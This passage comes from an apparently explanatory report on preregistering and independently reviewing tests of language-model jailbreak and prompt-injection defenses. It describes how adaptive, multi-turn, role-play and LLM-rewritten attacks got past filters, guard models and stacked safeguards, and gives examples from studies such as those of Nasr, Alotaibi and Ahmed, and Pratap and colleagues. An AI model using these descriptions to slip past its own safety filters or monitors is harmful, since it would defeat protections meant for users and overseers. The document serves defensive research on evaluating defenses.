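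Two years later, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) offered a template in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. They showed by example how much a problem's definition can matter. A model that predicts whether a social media post will get at least 10 reposts can be nearly 100% accurate, mainly because so few posts get that many. But a model that predicts the number of reposts from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first as a success and never mention the second.

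Their template has two parts, because nobody can describe a finished model before building it:

- **Before training**, researchers state the question, what they will predict and from which data, how they will set aside the test data, how they will measure success, and which simpler methods they will compare against.
- **After choosing a final model but before testing it**, they record the method and its settings, whether they have already looked at the test data, and anything they have changed since the first part.

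Hofman and his co-authors watched six PhD students use the template in 90-minute sessions to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome measures and 24 possible predictors. Several students had to be pushed to commit to one approach, and would probably have tried more than one and kept the best if left alone. During training, one student decided that another way to fill in missing answers was better, but stuck to the registered method.

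The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described changes that involved going back to the test data, which would have made the new score unreliable unless they reported doing so. Five of the six still saw value in the template. The sessions involved only six students and no comparison group working without the template, so they show how people might use it but not how much it improves results.

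The template is meant to estimate honestly how a model will perform on new data of the same kind. Hofman and his co-authors warn that it does not correct for data that differ from the test set or for a badly chosen measure of success. Both limits are serious for defenses, since an attacker deliberately looks for inputs unlike those in the test.

### Cheap experiments

Vaccaro's proposal is closer to tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection because it covers experiments on language models. To show how much the researcher's choices matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate toward it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for handling extreme answers, which made 2,430 versions of the experiment.

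She scored each version on an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The scores ranged from below 0, meaning that estimates moved away from the number, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed humanlike anchoring and report that the effect held across models, although other combinations would have supported the opposite conclusion.

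The simulation shows how much researchers could select among results, but not how often they do. Most of the variation also comes from changing the experiment itself, since only the rule for extreme answers is a choice about analysis. Some models may really show anchoring on some questions and not on others. In that case, no single version of the experiment gives the right answer, and it is a mistake to generalize from a few versions.

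Besides the model version, settings and prompts, Vaccaro's template asks for several things that an ordinary psychology form leaves out:

- How many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, and whether those trials shaped the hypothesis.
- What they will do with refusals and garbled answers, and how often they will retry.
- The exact version and instructions of any model used as a judge.
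- Every variation they will use to check that the result is robust, with a promise to report all of them.

Researchers can also preregister rules for changing their plan. For example, they might commit to giving the model 500 more tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot test is below 20%.

The economist John Horton and his colleagues have argued that preregistering experiments with language models makes little sense, because they find it hard to see the benefit when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary. Recruiting people is expensive, which restricts how many versions of a study a psychologist can try, but someone testing a language model faces almost no limit. She compares this with reviews of published research, which anyone can reanalyze at almost no cost. Registering those reviews has wide support because researchers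 have so much freedom to choose which studies and outcomes to include.

A stronger form of the objection is that experiments that take few resources to run also take few to check, so publishing the code should be enough. Vaccaro answers that the code reproduces only the published version and doesn't show what the researchers tried before it. She also doubts that busy reviewers will test the alternatives. Carlini did need the public code to find the bug in Sabre, and no registered plan would have revealed it. But the code for many published defenses no longer runs, so many claims go unchecked.

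Preregistration is also easier to fake when experiments are cheap and quick to run. A team can run hundreds of versions in an afternoon and register the best one the next morning as if it were a plan. In her template, Vaccaro asks researchers to confirm that they have not yet collected data and to disclose their earlier trials. She concedes that researchers can lie, but expects a dated record to make lying riskier, especially if they must also share the raw outputs.

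She also considers the complaint that any single registered version is arbitrary. She proposes registering a set of models, prompts and settings, and a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average or the worst case. An average may be reasonable for a study of anchoring, but a test of a defense should usually report the worst case, since attackers will use whatever works best.

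## How to preregister a test of a defense

The main objection to preregistering a test of a defense is that nobody can write down in advance what an attacker who uses whatever works best will do. A team that lists every attack beforehand has planned a static test. MELON and PIGuard both had perfect scores on such a test before Nasr and colleagues beat them with an adaptive search. Filing the list in a public registry would only have made those scores look more trustworthy.

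A team can preregister the terms of the test and leave the choice of attack open. It records its claim, the threat model, the attacker's budget, the exact version of the defense, the scoring rule, how much worse the defense may make the system for ordinary users, when testing stops and what result would count as a failure. The attacker can read the code, study the system's replies and change methods at any time within those terms.

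A claim about a defense covers every attacker within the threat model, so trying twenty attacks and keeping the most successful one brings the measured success rate closer to the true one. In a psychology study, by contrast, choosing the best of twenty analyses can produce a false finding. A team can still make a defense look stronger than it is through its choices about how hard the attacker tries, what counts as a successful attack, and which version of the defense to test.

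### What to fix before the test

A usable claim specifies a number, a kind of harmful goal and a kind of attacker. Writing these down would have exposed the disagreement over which attacks Sabre had to withstand, and it would make re-tests easier. Nasr and colleagues found no common test procedure among the twelve defenses they tested, so they had to follow each original paper's procedure. But stating a threat model doesn't make the attacker strong, since a team can openly register and pass a test against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense.

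The budget needs a minimum as well as a maximum, since a team that allows 10,000 queries may stop after 100. It also needs a unit that measures real effort. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an attack that was meant to try each harmful request in a hundred different ways. When the researchers counted, they found that it had sent only one distinct prompt per request. The attack filled in a fixed template and the model always chose its most likely reply, so the hundred tries differed only through tiny numerical variations on the server. Preregistering a hundred distinct prompts, rather than a hundred tries, would have exposed the problem. Stating the budget also lets readers object that it is too small, although they can't learn from it what a larger one would have found, such as the leak that came only in round 277 of Deep and colleagues' test.

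A team can freeze a defense by publishing a hash of its files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. A published hash for Sabre would have settled whether rounding was part of the defense. The frozen files should include settings such as the message format, which Beyer and colleagues showed can change the result considerably.

Freezing an evaluation program before a test also freezes any bugs in it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a program that had been sending a model the correct answers along with the questions. Repeating the test on new data did not reveal the error, because every call contained it. When Xu and Chen later planted known errors, repeating the test through the same program reproduced the false result in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate.

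Registering the scoring rule would prevent a team from choosing one after seeing the results, but the rule could still be a bad one. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) gives an example in which the attacker asked about physical assault and the model wrote about "assault on the internet". Earlier scoring methods counted this answer as a successful attack, and a team that registered and followed one of them would make the same mistake.

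The plan should also say which prompts and defense setups the results will include. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the researchers tested the defended models on a new, more advanced set of 74 prompts and reported only the defense setups that had run reliably. They disclosed both choices, but harder prompts make a defense look worse and dropping unreliable setups can make it look better, so readers can't tell how much the defenses themselves changed the results. A plan that required the same prompts for defended and undefended models, and included a rule for setups that break, would have avoided this problem.

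A team can easily set a limit on how much a defense may worsen the system for ordinary users. Such a limit would have ruled out Attention Tracker, which made the system much worse at ordinary tasks. The team should also specify the harmless test requests in advance, because almost any filter does well on easy ones.

The stopping rule should keep the attacker working on each goal until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. Otherwise a team can end the test while its defense still looks good.

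Finally, the plan needs to state what result would count as a failure of the defense and what result would void the test. The test is void if the attack rarely works even without the defense. This rule would have excluded the fixed attack that never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini. A similar check would have flagged Sabre's graph, which showed more than 60% accuracy where no classifier can do much better than 10%. The check would have revealed that the number was meaningless, though not where the bug was. But these checks would miss the most common failure, which is testing a defense with an attack that wasn't designed to beat it. The fixed attack that MELON stopped, for example, did work on an undefended model but had not been adapted to MELON.

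### A worked example

Suppose a team claims that its jailbreak filter holds attackers to a success rate of at most 5%, and wants to test this on 200 harmful goals. Its plan might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Attackers succeed on at most 5% of harmful goals like those in a named collection |
| Threat model | A chat user who has the filter's code but cannot change the system |
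| Budget | 80 hours of practice on other goals, then up to 500 distinct prompts per test goal |
| Freeze | Hash of the code, weights and settings, filed before practice begins |
| Scoring | A named judge model with fixed instructions; two people review a random sample of its decisions and every reported success |
| Cost to users | At most 2 percentage points more refusals on 1,000 named harmless requests |
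| Stopping rule | Test all 200 goals, drawn at random after practice ends |
| Failure condition | Five or more successes leave the claim unsupported; the test is void if the attack succeeds on fewer than half the goals without the filter |

If the true success rate is exactly 5%, the attacker will succeed on ten goals on average. The team needs a result so low that chance would rarely produce it in that case. The probability of at most k successes is

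P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(200, i) · 0.05ⁱ · 0.95²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k

where C(200, i) is the number of ways to choose i goals out of 200. The probability is 2.6% for four successes or fewer and 6.2% for five or fewer. A one-sided 95% bound accepts a risk of at most 5%, so the filter passes with at most four successes. Four out of 200 is a measured rate of 2%, and puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 4.5%. With five successes the measured rate is still only 2.5%, but the upper limit is 5.2%, just above the claim.

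It would take about 16 successes to show that the claim is false, because a filter with a true rate of 5% would reach that number only 4.4% of the time. Anything from 5 to 15 leaves the question open, and the plan should say so before the results give the team a reason to describe 12 successes as encouraging.

A good defense can fail this test. A filter with a true attack success rate of 1% would pass 95% of the time, but one with a rate of 2% would pass only 63% of the time. With 400 goals, the same calculation allows 12 successful attacks, and the second filter would pass about 94% of the time. Checking early makes the test too easy to pass. If the team checks the bound after 100, 150 and 200 goals and stops at the first pass, a filter with a true rate of exactly 5% passes 5.6% of the time instead of 2.6%.

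All of this assumes that the results for different goals are independent. The attacker can practice freely beforehand and can respond to the model within each test goal, but must not use what they learn from one test goal on another. The goals must also be different enough that the result for one doesn't help predict the result for another. If they come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the 200 goals count as only about 105 independent ones under Kaur's correction, and a measured rate of 2% no longer supports the claim.

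The bound allows for luck in which goals the team drew, but not for attacks that nobody tried.

### Seven safeguards tested together

A defense's measured failure rate can depend heavily on which attacks are tried. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a guard model, which is a language model trained to screen prompts and responses. Their first attack repeatedly recombined stock sentences, keeping the most promising combinations, and got past the guard in 9 of 300 attempts. In their second attack, a language model read each reply and rewrote the request. This attack succeeded in 58 of 300 attempts, though it typically tried only 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first. A team that had registered only the first attack would have estimated the guard's failure rate at 3%, with a 95% interval reaching 5.6%.

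The guard was one of seven safeguards in a preregistered study of whether stacking them works. Developers stack safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses, which depends on how often they fail on the same inputs. If two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same prompts, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

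If each lets through 20% and their failures are unrelated, 4% of the prompts get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, 12% do.

Before the first run, Alotaibi and Ahmed fixed their hypotheses, the families of related safeguards and the main pairs to compare. They kept the plan, with a dated amendment, in the project's own code repository. An independent registry would be better evidence of the date, because people can rewrite the history of a repository they control. They optimized new attack prompts for each safeguard, using knowledge of how it worked, rather than fixing the prompts in advance. They used 100 harmful requests and repeated the whole search three times.

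The main result was negative. Separate attacks on two safeguards tended to succeed on the same requests, but so did two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards. The correlation between those undefended runs averaged 0.620 across three estimates. Only 5 of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 spread among the three estimates. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the study could not trace their shared failures to particular combinations of designs.

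Testing the safeguards one at a time also made the whole system look better than it was. Based on the individual results, Alotaibi and Ahmed expected the six safeguards other than the guard to let through 47% of attacks when combined, but they let through 57%. With all seven safeguards, the system refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with an expected 60%. The model alone refused 8%. Researchers should therefore plan to freeze and test the complete system that people will use.

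Two details of the study are useful for anyone writing such a plan. First, the judge model refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses, most of them from attacks that had worked. Counting these refusals as failed attacks would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards. Second, the first two runs on another model, Llama 2, seemed to clearly confirm the main result, but the third left too much noise to conclude anything. A team that had not fixed the number of runs in advance could have stopped after two and reported a confirmation.

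Alotaibi and Ahmed disclosed two departures from the plan. They could not measure one of the pairs of safeguards they had planned to compare, because one safeguard in it let nothing through, so they added another pair. They had also registered a hypothesis about whether the combined refusal rate would match what independent safeguards would produce, but reported a broader claim, that refusals of harmless requests are what limits how many safeguards a developer can stack. The first change was hard to avoid, but the broader claim deserves less weight than a registered result.

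The researchers got their best score with all seven safeguards together, which stopped all 300 attacks on Llama 2. They were careful to report this as no successful attack found within the stated budget, not as a success rate of zero.

### Predicting how a defense would fail

To narrow the gap left by untried attacks, a team can identify the assumptions its defense relies on. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) did this in *Breaking the Assumptions* for six jailbreak defenses that screen or rewrite prompts or monitor conversations. For each defense, they stated the assumption, then predicted the pattern the results would show if jailbreaks written in ordinary language broke that assumption.

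Erase-and-Check, for instance, deletes text from the end of a prompt and screens what remains. This works if the attack is a string added to the end of a harmful request. A role-play jailbreak has no such string, so Pratap and colleagues predicted that deleting more text would make no difference. The attack success rate was 13.16% whether the defense deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Another defense checks a conversation for turns that look harmful. The team predicted that it would miss attacks that spread a harmful request over several polite messages. It raised no alarm in 2,220 of 2,526 successful jailbreaks.

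They turned the method into a four-step audit to run before deploying a defense:

1. Write down the assumption, working it out from the design if the paper doesn't state it.
2. Check the arithmetic of any guarantee. Some defenses make several altered copies of a prompt and take a vote. At the usual 95% level, a vote of five copies can't certify anything even if all five agree, because at least six are needed.
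3. Report where the defense raises the attack success rate as well as where it lowers it.
4. Try at least one attack that takes several turns.

The third step is easy to misread. In the team's results, the attack success rate was higher with a defense than without one in 11 of 30 comparisons. The largest rise, from 24% to 38%, had a p-value of about 0.03. But the team didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and chance could easily produce one such result among 30. Some of the rises can't be real effects. For example, one model's rate rose from 0% to 5% under a filter that only blocks prompts and so can't make a model more likely to answer.

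Pratap and colleagues state that they used 100 jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, that nobody had tuned against the defenses. The failures they found are therefore convincing, but a defense that had passed would still have needed an adaptive test. The paper is also unclear about when the team fixed its predictions, giving the time as before any run in one place and before anyone inspected the results in another. An independent timestamp would show whether the predictions came before the runs.

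### Waiting for the next model

A team can always try its test on an existing model before registering the test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this in studies that use language models to label data. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, then registers it along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The final analysis is run on the first eligible model released after registration, so nobody outside the developer could have tried the procedure on that model beforehand.

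They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, language models judged whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the share written by AI should have been zero. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The correct answer was the second day about half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They called a combination hacked if a model using it labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

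Hacked settings failed to give the same false result on the next model in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues then followed their own rule by registering their plan on March 25, 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven settings hacked on the previous model did not give the same false result on Grok 4.20.

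The diary figure is less impressive than it looks. If the models had guessed at random on each of the 100 pairs, 31% of settings would have reached 53%, and 69% of those would have fallen short on the next model. Much of what the protocol blocked may therefore have been lucky results rather than settings that exploited one model's quirks. Blocking lucky results is also useful, but other kinds of fresh test could do it.

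Using a newer model would not be enough on its own. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result under at least one of the 11 settings, so a researcher who waited without committing could have searched for such a result. For someone registering on a random date during the study, the median wait for a new model was only about ten days.

Thomas and colleagues did not test defenses, so applying their rule to defenses is an inference. A security team could register its defense and test procedure, then run both on the next eligible model. This might expose a defense that worked only because of one model's quirks. If the defense involves retraining the model, the team would have to freeze the training recipe instead of the finished weights.

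The extension also has a problem that the original studies did not. If an old attack fails on a new model, the defense looks better than it is, whereas a hacked labeling setting that fails on a new model removes a false finding. The attacker therefore needs time to adapt to the new model while the defense stays frozen. The new model may also resist attacks so well on its own that the test shows little about the defense. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the first attack succeeded on about 74 of 100 requests against the undefended main model but only about 15 against Llama 2, which was too few for several of the planned comparisons.

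### Trial runs before the plan

If the evaluation doesn't need an unreleased model, a team can attack its defense in private, adjust it until the attacks fail, and then register, with a genuine timestamp, a test it knows the defense will pass. Private testing is good practice because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The problem comes when the final test repeats the attacks that guided the fixes.

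A plan can include a list of earlier trials, as in Vaccaro's template. Xu and Chen disclosed their pilot and logged which results they had already seen. They also published a hash and a time for each plan. In their fourth study, they did not publish one set of hashes before the first call in the replication run, so they labeled all of that study's results as descriptive. They still consider the next-model rule a stronger standard than theirs, because freezing their plans fixed the rules but did not prevent earlier tuning to a particular model.

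*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a study of how often language models withhold medical information that a patient needs, provides a useful format for disclosing changes to a preregistered plan. For each hypothesis, a table lists the registered test, the test as run and any difference. It shows that 540 of the 785 main scores came from pilot data that the plan had excluded. It also shows that Gringras skipped a planned check, which required changes to the main AI scorer's instructions if the scorer did not agree well enough with physicians.

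That check might have mattered. Only seven responses were scored by both the AI and the two physicians. On a scale from 0 to 4, the AI's average score for harm from missing information was 1.43, while the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. Seven responses are too few to settle which scores were right, but because of the disclosure, readers know that this is uncertain.

Complete logs make it harder to leave things out. Palisade Research, which demonstrates AI risks to policymakers, sends every call to a language model through an independent service that records it, so its researchers can't change the record later. Volkov (2025) explains in *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* that they also store all the data with the code and generate the charts and the paper automatically. Anyone on the team can trace a figure in a chart, such as 13%, back to the judge's decisions and then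 to the original model outputs. When a critic attacked one of its studies in a widely shared thread, Palisade showed him the data and he withdrew his claim.

In a test of a defense, such a log could show how many distinct prompts the attacker sent, whether the defense changed and whether the attacker used the whole budget. It would have made the single repeated prompt in *Depth, Not Breadth* easy to spot. But the log would not include any trials a team ran from another account, and trials run on the team's own computers with a downloaded open model would leave no outside record.

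A team could also register many plans in private and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that the Open Science Framework makes plans public after an embargo. These measures make selective disclosure harder, but they don't reveal trials the team never registered. A test can rule out rehearsal only if it includes something the team could not have had, such as an unreleased model or attacks that outsiders have kept secret.

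## Registered reports and acceptance before results

In a registered report, reviewers read the plan for testing a defense before the experiment and can demand a stronger attack. Ordinary preregistration does not require anyone to review the plan. If the reviewers of a registered report accept the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whether the defense holds or breaks, so the designers do not lose the publication if their own attack succeeds.

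### Two rounds of review

The neuropsychology journal *Cortex* launched registered reports in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted the format, according to the guide *Practical routes to preregistration*. Authors first submit their question, methods and planned analysis. If the editor and reviewers think the study can answer a worthwhile question, the journal grants "in-principle acceptance", which guarantees publication as long as the authors follow the agreed methods and discuss the results properly. The authors then run the study, and reviewers compare the finished paper with the plan. Authors can add analyses they thought of later, but changes to the plan must be minor and need the editor's approval.

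With plain preregistration, readers have to find and check the plan themselves, and few do. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* notes that departures from the plan are easier to spot when reviewers assess both the plan and the final paper. Outside checks also protect researchers from their own mistakes. In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), the researchers report finding no evidence that the small program they wrote to enforce their registrations ever ran.

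Researchers do not always distinguish "preregistration" from "registered report". *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) treats the terms as synonyms, and machine learning workshops have used "pre-registration" for plans that reviewers accepted before the experiments were run.

A simpler alternative is to let researchers finish the study but hide the results from reviewers. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), which covers research on search and recommendation systems, made this its main proposal and suggested that conferences also try the two-stage version. Hiding the results would stop reviewers from rejecting a paper because its defense broke, but they would see the attack plan only after the researchers had carried it out.

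### Evidence from psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Van den Akker and colleagues found almost no such gap for preregistered studies, so acceptance before the results may matter more than having a plan.

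The two groups of papers may also have tested different kinds of hypotheses. Scheel and colleagues drew the ordinary papers at random and did not match them to the registered reports by topic. Researchers may prefer registered reports for testing findings they doubt. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, for example, describes a large project that used the format to repeat published cancer experiments. Tests of doubted findings may fail more often than tests of ideas that researchers already have reason to believe.

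Unpublished negative results are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose ordinary studies also supported their first hypothesis 44% of the time. The 146 positive papers in the sample would then correspond to about 186 negative studies. The sample contained only 6, so about 97% of negative studies would have to be missing from the literature. More likely, some researchers also adjusted their analyses until the results were positive, and some of the gap reflects differences in the hypotheses tested. Scheel and colleagues are also cautious, describing less publication bias, fewer false positives or both as "a plausible factor".

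Van den Akker and colleagues cite a study by Schäfer and Schwarz in which the average effect was 0.18 in registered reports and 0.22 in other preregistered papers. This small difference suggests that the format may add less to preregistration than the 44% figure implies.

Parapsychology is an unusual test of registered reports because psychic powers probably don't exist, in which case every significant result is a false positive. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* introduced a form of registered report in the 1970s. In an analysis titled *Registered reports*, 8.4% of the statistical tests in registered papers were significant, compared with 28.4% in unregistered ones. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Differences in topic did not explain the gap. In a 2026 reanalysis, Wiseman and Watt got higher figures, 16% and 47%, but the ratio was still about one to three.

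Registered reports also seem to be better studies. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* summarizes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The registered reports scored much higher for rigor and about the same for novelty and creativity. The difference in rigor may be because reviewers improved the plans or because careful researchers chose the format. The evidence was still thin when O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, set out to compare more closely matched papers.

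### Three workshops in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have tried the format at three workshops. The first was a small trial at a computer vision conference, and CVF's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019) collects the proposals.

A full trial followed in December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) wrote in *The pre-registration experiment* that they organized it because the field rewarded papers that beat the best score on a benchmark, so researchers left out their negative results and other groups wasted time repeating them. Authors therefore submitted an argument for their idea and a plan for testing it, without results, and ran the experiments after acceptance. The results volume, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2021), contains 23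 papers, two of them on adversarial robustness. Seven of the eight proposals presented as talks became papers in it.

The organizers, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, called the 2020 workshop a successful pilot in *The pre-registration workshop* and said that several people had asked them to repeat it. They held another in 2021, and its website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, gives the schedule. Proposals of up to five pages were due on September 19. Reviewers had eight days to assess them, and authors learned the decision on October 22. Authors then had until May 7, 2022, about six and a half months, to run the experiments and submit a full paper. A second review would check that they had made "a good-faith attempt" to complete the planned experiments.

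This time reviewers accepted ten proposals, but only three became papers in the results volume, according to dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021). It is unclear what happened to the other seven, which may have been abandoned, published elsewhere or rejected in the second review. The organizers had called the pilot a success before these outcomes were known.

The workshop does not seem to have continued. dblp's index of its proceedings, *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, lists only the 2020 and 2021 editions. In *Position*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) concluded that preregistration "has not caught on" in machine learning, partly because the field moves fast and researchers need to be flexible. They still suggested that conferences consider splitting review into two phases.

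### Objections from AI and language researchers

AI journals have been no quicker to adopt the format. For a column on the subject, Norwegian AI researcher Odd Erik Gundersen checked the websites of the twenty highest-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports. The column is undated, but a later paper on language research cites it as 2021. That date fits Gundersen's count of more than 250 journals offering the format in all fields, since the total had passed 300 by late 2021.

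Gundersen also wrote that he found "no traces" of registered reports in AI. He missed the NeurIPS workshop, which accepted its first proposals in 2020 and published the results in July 2021. This omission doesn't affect his finding about journals, because the workshop published in a proceedings series.

He thought the format suited experiments that test a hypothesis, but not theory or exploratory work. He also noted that the extra review takes time, and that most AI conferences have a single deadline, which leaves no room for a second stage. He still thought journals should offer the format. A claim that attackers succeed against a defense at most 5% of the time is a hypothesis, so the format suits a test of that claim. But finding the attack is exploratory, so the plan has to leave that part open.

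In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argued for registered reports in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. They argued that reviewers could correct a flawed design before researchers spent money and energy on it, and that researchers with an accepted plan could take their time without fear that another team would publish first. They found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration, two of which shared a plan of their own. They also drew up questions for researchers to answer before different kinds of study. Before an error analysis, for example, researchers would state what errors they expected a system to make, how they would pick the outputs to examine, and how many people would judge them.

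Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, replied with a dialogue between a supporter and a skeptic. The skeptic worries that researchers who have publicly committed to an idea will defend it more stubbornly, and that a public plan will either scare other teams off the topic or let a richer laboratory finish first. The supporter answers that early feedback improves experiments, and that reviewers who have read the plan will need less time for the final paper.

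A registered report on a broken defense would usually be more conclusive than one on a defense that held, because a single attack that exceeds the claimed attack success rate is enough to refute the claim. The skeptic points out that negative results in language research are hard to establish and often not worth much, because a researcher can show that a technique helps by finding one setting where it does, but can't show that it never helps without trying every setting.

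Søgaard and colleagues propose a compromise in which only confirmatory research where a false result could do serious harm, such as work on legal or medical systems, would have to go through two-stage review. They argue that other language research needs the format less because experiments are quick to repeat and others soon correct mistakes. That is only partly true of defenses, since papers can go on citing a broken defense for years. The requirement seems to apply to a defense that a company will rely on to protect users, but not to an early idea for one.

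### A defense paper in two stages

In the worked example, the designers of a jailbreak filter claim that attackers succeed on at most 5% of harmful goals. For the first stage, they would submit the plan from that example, the filter's design, and a record of everything they had already tried against the filter. They would also show that their attack works without the filter.

The most important reviewer would be someone who has broken similar defenses. Such a reviewer could have pointed out that a single gradient step was too weak an attack for testing one 2018 image defense. A careful reader of the JBShield design might have noticed that an attacker needed to suppress only one of its two signals. The reviewer could also insist that a separate team carry out the attack, which would help address the skeptic's worry that researchers defend their own ideas.

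Researchers broke thirteen image defenses in 2020 by studying each one closely, but a reviewer with eight days and several other proposals to read may not find a defense's weakness. Reviewers should therefore approve the attacker's budget, access and freedom to adapt, and treat any attacks they suggest as the minimum to be tried.

Guaranteed publication also carries a risk, because if reviewers approve a weak attack, the journal has promised to publish a misleading success. Reviewers can't reject the final paper for its methods, which Van Miltenburg and colleagues count as an advantage. An adequate attack can also become outdated, since a better one may appear between acceptance and the test. The plan could require the attacker to try every relevant method published before the test begins.

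Acceptance should also depend on checks of the test itself. Reviewers of Sabre's plan would probably not have found the bug in its evaluation code, but they could have required the paper to show, before publication, that accuracy fell to about 10% when the attacker was allowed to turn every image gray.

If the filter breaks, the paper reports the attack and how much effort it took. Researchers currently have little reason to write such a paper, because the field seldom counts breaking a single defense as a contribution. If the filter holds, the paper reports the upper limit on the attack's success rate and the attack budget that limit is based on. In both cases, the second-stage reviewers check the hash, the attacker's logs and any departures from the plan.

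Designers often want to change a defense partway through. A journal could apply the usual rule, that only minor changes are allowed and the editor must approve them, as follows:

| Change | What the authors do |
|---|---|
| They fix a crash that has no effect on what the filter blocks | Ask the editor's approval and file a new hash |
| They retrain the filter before the test begins | Send the new version to the reviewers and give the attacker fresh practice time |
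| A developer withdraws the model that the filter protects | Agree on a replacement with the reviewers and repeat the test without the filter |
| They patch the filter after an attack succeeds | Publish the result for the frozen version and treat the patched filter as a new defense |

The last case matters most. The designers could describe the patch as exploratory work in the same paper, but to claim that the patched filter is secure, they would need a new plan and an attacker with time to adapt.

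Designers whose filter breaks could also withdraw the paper, and nobody would hear about the failure. One protection is to publish the plan as soon as reviewers accept it. Gundersen describes a version of the format that publishes the plan as one paper and the results as a second. He thought a conference would confuse readers by publishing plans whose results never arrived, but for a defense, a plan with no results would be a useful warning. The 2021 workshop put its accepted proposals online, so anyone can see which seven have no paper in the results volume.

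### Where a team could submit

A team that wanted to do this today would have few venues to choose from. The Alignment Journal, a new venue for research on AI alignment, seems a natural candidate, but the plans it announced in April 2026 do not include acceptance before results. They do include paying reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, which might persuade experts to study an attack plan closely. Under the scope it published in September, the journal welcomes negative results, including refutations of published work. But its editors will reject attack and defense results without review if they do not engage with theory, a rule that would have excluded most of the broken defenses on record.

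At least one computer security venue, a 2022 workshop at the NDSS conference, has accepted registered reports on fuzzing. Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs to find bugs, and it resembles attacking a defense because both involve searching for inputs that make a system fail. The large security and machine learning conferences that publish most defenses do not appear to offer registered reports.

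Conferences and journals could start with smaller steps. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro recommends that they at least ask authors whether they preregistered a study and, if not, why. She also suggests separate tracks for preregistered work. Neither step would guarantee publication if a defense failed, but organizers could try offering that guarantee in a separate track.

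*On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (2026) goes further. It proposes replacing the ordinary paper at ICSE, the leading software engineering conference, and similar venues with a "Registered Proposal" and a later "Results Report". Once reviewers had accepted a proposal, any team could run the study, though the team that wrote it would get a head start. Conflicting results would be treated as evidence of how robust the finding is. For an AI safety defense, this would let several rival teams attack the same frozen version under the same rules, so the designers' own attack would no longer be the only one on record.

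## Red-team escrow and sealed tests

When rival teams attack the same frozen defense, someone has to make sure that it stays frozen and that its designers have not seen the attacks in advance. In business, an escrow agent is a third party who holds money or documents until both sides have done what they promised. Researchers have tried or proposed three ways of applying this idea to attacks and defenses, loosely called red-team escrow here.

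| Arrangement | How it works | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed attacks | Attackers lock in their attacks before the designers freeze the defense | Designers tuning the defense to those attacks | The attacks cannot adapt |
| Frozen defense | Designers hand over a fixed version, and independent attackers then work on it | Designers patching the defense mid-test or relying on their own weak attack | The result depends on the attackers' skill and effort |
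| Joint custody | A trusted body holds both the attacks and the defense and runs the test | Either side learning the other's secrets | Both sides must trust the body |

### Sealing an attack with a hash

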